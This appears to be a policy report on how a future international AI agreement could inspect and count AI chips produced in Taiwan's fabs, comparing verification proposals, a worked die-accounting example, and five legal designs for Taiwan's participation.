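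Taiwan has also helped write some non-binding AI texts. Since 2023 it has been an observer in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. In 2025 it co-signed the group's statement on AI and human rights, according to *International AI Initiatives* by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. In 2026 it joined the APEC ministers' statement in Chengdu. Neither text covers the testing of frontier AI models.

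Chiang's worry is better founded for technical standards. If a foreign AI rule became a trade barrier, Taiwan could object at the WTO, where it is a full member. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers products such as medical devices, though perhaps not a chatbot sold as a service. But the agreement also requires members to base their rules on international standards where these exist, and Taiwan has no seat in ISO or the International Telecommunication Union. Its objection could therefore fail because the foreign rule followed a standard that Taiwan had no chance to amend.

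China and the international network of AI safety institutes are already competing to shape how AI models are tested. At the International Telecommunication Union's summit in Geneva in July 2026, a Chinese government research institute launched an initiative to pool model evaluations and benchmarks from around the world. The network is also developing testing methods. If governments start to require tests by one of these methods before a model or device goes on sale, Taiwan's evaluation centre will have to adopt the method as it stands, making Taiwan a rule-taker. Japan, South Korea and Singapore will have helped to write at least one of these methods.

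## Monitoring chip factories under a future AI agreement

No government has yet let inspectors into its chip factories for the sake of AI safety. Several groups of researchers have worked out how it could be done, and their plans rely on AI chips coming from only a few fabs, most of them in Taiwan. The plans describe cameras, registers and serial numbers in detail, but contain much less on what would give an inspector the right to enter a fab in Taiwan.

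### Why the count starts at the fab

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements through hardware. It divides the work into three tasks: stopping forbidden training on chips that inspectors know about, sending every new chip to a monitored site, and finding chips that are already hidden.

Finding hidden chips is the hardest task. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plants that are usually visible in satellite images. The coolers of a 1,000-chip data centre look like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Sales records help only partly. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much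 of the rest, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

If inspectors register every new chip as it leaves the factory and track it to a monitored site, the number of hidden chips does not grow, and inspectors need to search for them only once, when the agreement begins.

By Koopmanschap and Barten's tally, six of the eight proposals would track chip production and seven would keep a register of where chips are, but only three include fab inspections. The last figure looks too low, because *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also calls for on-site fab inspections but isn't counted among the three, even though Koopmanschap worked on both papers.

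The comparison covers only technical feasibility. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems "may bind earlier than technical limits", and in Taiwan they almost certainly would.

### What three proposals ask of fabs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the most complete set of checks. Chipmakers would register their factories (fabs) with a central body and document every handover of chips and parts along the supply chain. Inspectors would visit the fabs, install cameras, interview staff and audit stocks to confirm that each fab has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. They would then track the chips from fewer than 20 fabs to the data centres.

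If the agreement required chips to have built-in controls, such as a way to report their location, a small group of experts from each country would also study the designs and test a few finished chips picked at random. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up fab inspections in under a year. But they have little confidence in such estimates, which assume that governments worldwide would have the kind of political will the United States had after the September 2001 attacks.

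The proposals for monitoring fabs are mostly designed for the United States and China to check on each other, and they do not deal with Taiwan's status. In Taiwan, "experts from each country" would presumably include Chinese specialists, and Taipei would have to admit them to the plants that China's chipmakers most want to copy.

Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan centres on a global registry. Makers of high-performance AI chips would report how many they produce, to what specifications and for whom, and would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger. Inspectors would make regular and surprise visits to compare a fab's output logs with customs papers and the purchases that big cloud companies report. Governments would also set production quotas. A company that broke the rules could lose its production licence or its access to chip-making machines and design software.

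The plan mentions Taiwan twice: as a member of the "Chip 4" group, which would help define which chips count, and as one of the governments that would divide quotas among their manufacturers. It treats Taiwan like any other participant but doesn't explain how Taiwan would join. Chip 4 has done little since 2023, and the plan proposes coordinating quotas through an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers. Taiwan would first have to be able to join one of these.

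*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models had already passed by 2025, and would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared site. Under Article VI, an inspectorate would monitor the production of memory and processors, then testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips are installed in a declared data centre. A fab that the inspectorate cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China would form an executive council, in which each could veto the inspectorate's decisions.

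The draft's authors do address Taiwan. They suggest a three-party arrangement like the one for its nuclear sites, or a declaration by Taiwan that it considers itself bound and will accept inspections. They give this only a few sentences, and it clashes with other parts of their draft:

- Article I allows only parties to own or operate factories for AI chips, so TSMC's fabs would break the rules as long as Taiwan stayed outside.
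- Article VI presumes that parties will refuse to sell chip-making equipment to anybody outside a party state, which would cut TSMC off from ASML's machines.
- Article X has the inspectorate pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing. It "does not filter or withhold information".
- Article XII permits military action, as a last resort, against AI hardware in any country that appears to be developing superintelligence, including countries outside the treaty.

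Article XII would probably worry Taipei most. It forbids using such an attack as a pretext for taking territory, but the council, which acts only by consensus, would judge whether an attack was justified. China could therefore block a finding against itself. The text is meant as an example for governments to negotiate over. A few exceptions would remove these clashes, but China would have to agree to each one.

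### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A fab in Taiwan processes 10,000 wafers a month for one AI processor. Each wafer has room for 60 dies, and the yield, the share of dies that work, is 70 per cent:

10,000 wafers × 60 dies × 0.70 = 420,000 good dies a month

The buyers report receiving 411,600 dies, which is 2 per cent fewer. That leaves 8,400 dies a month unexplained, or about 100,000 a year. If each became a chip as fast as an H100, a year's worth running together could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, based on the draft's assumptions about speed.

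Most gaps of this kind would have innocent causes. Some dies are waiting at the packaging plant, some broke on the way and some are in a warehouse. Inspectors would allow for these much as nuclear inspectors do when they account for plutonium:

unexplained dies = opening stock + good dies made − deliveries − confirmed scrap − closing stock

The yield is the weak point in this calculation. If the fab achieves 70 per cent but reports 68.6, its books show 411,600 good dies, exactly the number the buyers received, and the gap disappears. Each percentage point of yield equals 6,000 dies a month. An outsider would find it hard to tell that 68.6 is wrong, because yields differ between designs and rise as engineers gain experience. Chipmakers also sell some damaged dies with the faulty parts switched off, so the agreement would have to define a "good" die. To check the yield, inspectors would need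 the records from the fab's testing machines and a count of the dies it throws away, and they should probably watch the scrap being crushed.

Over a year, a small, steady bias in the reported yield can hide more missing dies than random measurement errors can. If inspectors know the yield only to within one percentage point, their monthly total could be wrong by 6,000 dies. They would notice 8,400 missing dies in a month, but not 4,200, which is 1 per cent of output. Over a year, random errors partly cancel out and grow only with the square root of the number of months, to about 21,000 dies. A loss of 4,200 dies a month adds up to 50,400, so inspectors would notice it. But if the fab understates its yield by one point every month, the error adds up to 72,000 dies and hides the whole loss.

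Without access to Taiwan's fabs, a treaty's inspectors could not do this calculation, because they would have nothing to compare with the buyers' figure of 411,600. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to confirm from outside that a fab has shut down, such as satellite images and electricity monitoring, but these cannot show how many AI chips a working fab makes.

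Other sources of information could partly substitute for monitoring the factories directly. A big customer such as Nvidia could report roughly how many wafers it ordered and how many good dies it received, but a front company buying for somebody else would not report honestly. Inspectors could also count high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. Each model of AI processor needs a fixed number of memory stacks, so the count would give a rough upper limit on the number of finished processors, though somebody with stolen dies could look for memory elsewhere. American law already requires TSMC to report some of its customers to Washington, but Beijing would have to trust Washington's account of those reports.

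### Five designs

An agreement could cover Taiwan's fabs in at least five ways. Scher and colleagues proposed one, the three-party inspection agreement, and their idea of a declaration by Taiwan is close to a second, recognised compliance. The other three, and most of the detail in all five, are this report's own extrapolations from Taiwan's arrangements in other fields.

| Design | Who signs | Who inspects | Who sees trade secrets | What happens on a breach | Taiwan's say |
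|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership under a functional name | Taiwan, alongside the member states | The inspectorate | Inspectors, and other members if the treaty allows it | The same penalties as for any member | A member's rights |
| Observer status | Nobody on Taiwan's behalf | Nobody, unless there is a separate agreement | Nobody | Taiwan has no duties to breach | It can speak but not vote |
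| Three-party inspection agreement | Taiwan, the United States and the inspectorate | The inspectorate, with American inspectors in reserve | Inspectors, and the United States if its own inspectors step in | The inspectorate reports it, and Washington can cut off supplies | It negotiates the terms but not later rules |
| Recognised compliance as a non-party | Nobody; Taiwan passes a law and the members accept it | Taiwan's officials, checked by outside auditors | Taiwan's officials, and auditors as far as Taiwan allows | Members withdraw recognition and restrict trade | It controls its own law but not the standard |
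| Contracts with companies | The inspectorate and firms such as TSMC | The inspectorate or a private auditor | Whoever the contract names | Damages, or loss of a certificate that buyers insist on | No formal role, but it can forbid the contract |

### A seat for Taiwan

Taiwan joined the WTO as a customs territory and the Pacific tuna commission as a fishing entity. An AI treaty could similarly admit "any territory that licenses its own production of advanced chips". Taiwan would then have the same duties as other members, and inspectors would have a clear right to enter its fabs.

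China may refuse to join any treaty that gives Taiwan a seat. It accepted Taiwan in the WTO, but at the time it was applying to join too. In talks on frontier AI, the United States would need China's signature at least as much as China needed America's, so it could not easily insist on including Taiwan.

Beijing also has its own reason to want Taiwan's fabs covered. Most of the AI chips they make go to American companies, so their records would be some of the best evidence of whether American developers were keeping to a limit. But Beijing could accept this and still reasonably argue that inspectors can count chips in Taiwan without Taiwan being a member. Membership is therefore the design China is least likely to accept.

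Taiwan might not want to join the draft treaty, because membership would put its largest industry at risk in return for a minor role. The United States and China would take the important decisions. Other members could raise complaints, request inspections, suggest amendments and help choose the inspectors for surprise visits to their own sites. A member that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its equipment for making advanced chips.

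Observer status would be easier for Beijing to accept, but it would not open any fabs to inspection, so it would be more useful as an addition to one of the other designs. An AI treaty could give observer status to any authority that admits inspectors to an advanced fab, for as long as it admits them, instead of through yearly invitations like those to the World Health Assembly. If China then got Taiwan excluded from a meeting, the inspectors could lose their access to Taiwan's fabs.

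### Inspection without a seat

A three-party agreement would suit both Taipei and Beijing better, because Taiwan would not join the treaty and neither government would have to sign beside the other. Taiwan has had such an agreement for its nuclear sites since 1971. AIT could sign for the United States and TECRO for Taiwan.

Beijing may not trust an arrangement in which the United States has such a large part. The nuclear precedent is weaker here than it looks, because the United States was trying to catch Taiwan building a bomb, which Beijing also wanted to prevent. With AI chips, the United States is home to the biggest buyers and is one of the governments the count is meant to check. Washington and Taipei might both gain from an undercount. A clause like the one in the nuclear agreement, which hands inspections back to the United States if the inspectorate fails, would do little to reassure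 China.

The drafters could meet part of this objection by leaving the counting entirely to the inspectorate and limiting Washington to guaranteeing supplies. They could also make the Netherlands the third party instead of the United States. The Netherlands can put pressure on a fab through ASML's machines and has no frontier developers on the American scale to protect. Beijing might answer, correctly, that the Dutch have repeatedly followed American export policy. It would probably need its own way to test the count.

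The inspectorate would also need the authority to sign an agreement with Taiwan. The IAEA relied on an approval from when Taiwan was a member, which the new inspectorate would not have. Under the draft treaty, China could veto an agreement with Taiwan when the inspectorate proposed it. The founding text should therefore authorise the inspectorate to make agreements with "whoever controls access" to an advanced fab. China would then consent once, in general terms, without having to approve a document that names Taiwan.

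If Taiwan instead copied the treaty's rules into its own law, the members would have to decide whether to recognise the result. As under the Montreal Protocol, a formal finding on Taiwan would imply a position on its political status. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by certifying factories instead of countries. TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, for example, could be certified without a decision on who has sovereignty over Tainan.

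*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) contrasts two kinds of international agency. One would monitor individual firms and computing sites, as the IAEA monitors reactors. The other, proposed earlier, would certify whole jurisdictions, as ICAO does in aviation. Belfield prefers the IAEA model for reasons unrelated to Taiwan. It would also suit Taiwan better, because an agency that certifies jurisdictions would first have to decide whether Taiwan counts as a jurisdiction.

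Under the draft treaty, however, a fab without certified monitoring must stop making AI chips, and either the United States or China can veto certification. China could therefore block TSMC's certification and claim that the treaty required its production lines to stop, which would cut off American developers' supply of chips. The United States would not agree to that. The drafters could reverse the rule, so that a fab that admits inspectors stays certified unless both governments vote to withdraw its certification.

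Outsiders would also doubt a check carried out only by Taiwanese officials, because Taiwan's government owns part of TSMC and depends on its exports. Japanese or Swiss auditors could check the fabs, much as the US aviation regulator checks Taiwan's supervision of its airlines. But once those auditors have full access to the records, the main difference between recognised compliance and a three-party agreement is that recognised compliance has no agreed procedure for disputes.

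The inspectorate would sign contracts with TSMC, the packaging companies and the server makers on what they report and whom they let in. No government would need to sign anything. Beijing might prefer this option, since it regularly deals with Taiwanese companies without treating Taiwan as a state. Taipei might resent being bypassed, since the contracts would not treat Taiwan as a state.

But a company can cancel a contract, and TSMC could easily afford the damages. The contracts would constrain TSMC only if others backed them, for example if Nvidia and the cloud companies bought only certified chips, or if ASML serviced machines only in inspected fabs. These are mostly American and allied companies, so Beijing would again worry about American control. Taiwan's government could also stop the scheme. Under its National Security Act, obtaining the country's core technologies for China by improper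 means can bring up to 12 years in prison, and the government's list of such technologies includes chip processes of 14 nanometres and below. TSMC would be unwise to admit inspectors without an official exemption.

### What inspectors could take away

Taiwan is likely to have two objections of its own, one of which concerns its name. It may refuse to appear in the treaty's records as part of China, although it tolerates the label "Taiwan, China" in the IAEA's footnotes. A chip registry could avoid this problem more easily than a list of states can, because it needs only the names of the company and the plant, and the plant's coordinates.

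The objection to Chinese inspectors is much more serious. An engineer from a Chinese chipmaker could learn a lot from a week inside TSMC's newest fab. A visitor could also note the power lines, gas supplies and other weak points of a plant that China might want to seize or disable. The draft treaty gives the inspected party the right to approve inspectors, but only for surprise visits to suspected sites. Taiwan would want the same right for routine visits. IAEA safeguards are a good precedent, because they let governments turn down individual inspectors.

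The draft requires the inspectorate to pass all its data to Beijing, so keeping Chinese inspectors out would not protect TSMC's secrets. A fab's yield is one of its most closely guarded figures, but the worked example shows that inspectors need it. The obvious compromise is for inspectors to examine the yield inside the plant and report only how many dies they cannot account for.

China would then have to trust a number that it could not check. As a partial check, Beijing could choose some batches at random each month for inspectors from countries acceptable to both sides to recount. A fab that did not know which batches would be chosen would find it hard to falsify only the counts for the others. Taipei could accept this because no Chinese official would enter the building, but Beijing would still depend on the inspectors' honesty.

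Inspectors could also learn a lot from outside a chip factory. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain missile plants for up to 13 years. The inspectors weighed vehicles large enough to carry a missile and sometimes X-rayed them. At the gate of a TSMC factory, inspectors could count sealed boxes of wafers without seeing how the wafers are made.

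Inspectors at the gate of a chip factory (fab) would find chips harder to recognise than missiles, because a box of wafers for phones looks much like a box of wafers for AI processors. They could identify AI processors more easily at the gate of a packaging plant, since the processors leave it with large stacks of memory attached. Inspectors could not determine the yield, the share of chips that work, from either gate, so gate inspections would reduce the number of visits inside a fab but not replace them.

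Companies in other industries have fought inspections over trade secrets. American drug companies worried that inspectors would take their formulas, and the United States gave this as one of its reasons for rejecting an inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. The chemical industry had similar worries but helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors now routinely visit commercial chemical plants. An AI inspectorate would benefit from having TSMC's engineers help design the accounting, whatever Taiwan's status in the treaty.

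### Choosing between China and Taiwan

If the other governments insisted on a full seat for Taiwan, China would probably stay out. The agreement would miss Chinese-made chips and Chinese training runs, just as a count by Pax Silica would. If they instead gave in to Beijing and treated Taiwan's fabs as being on Chinese territory, Taipei would almost certainly keep the inspectors out. The agreement might then open Chinese data centres to inspection, but it would have no independent count of most new chips.

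Which loss is worse depends on the agreement's purpose. A registry that only records where chips go could be useful without China, but a halt to frontier training could not. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. For a halt, the governments would need both China's signature and Taiwan's factory records.

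A three-party agreement that names fabs rather than territories has the best chance of getting both, provided that China accepts the inspectorate's power to sign it. Taiwan would bear most of the burden, since it would take on intrusive duties without a vote. Because only Taipei can let inspectors in, it could reasonably ask for something in return, such as observer status tied to access and a neutral panel to settle disputes.

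Taiwan could also ask all parties to promise not to attack inspected fabs. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, even in years of serious fighting. China might well ignore such a promise if it invaded Taiwan, but the promise would at least replace a clause that, as drafted, could give China a legal excuse to bomb TSMC.

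The order of the negotiations matters too. Scher and colleagues sketch a staged plan in which the United States and China begin with joint declarations and information exchanges, and turn to monitoring chip production only in the third stage. By then China would have a say over every detail of Taiwan's participation. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and expanded later. A chip count could also start small, with Taiwan, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and China could join later, as it did at the IAEA.

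Beijing might see the count as another way to enforce American export controls and reject its figures. The founding governments could make that less likely by publishing yearly totals of AI chips by the buyer's country. Beijing would then have a better idea, from the first year, of how much computing power American companies were adding.
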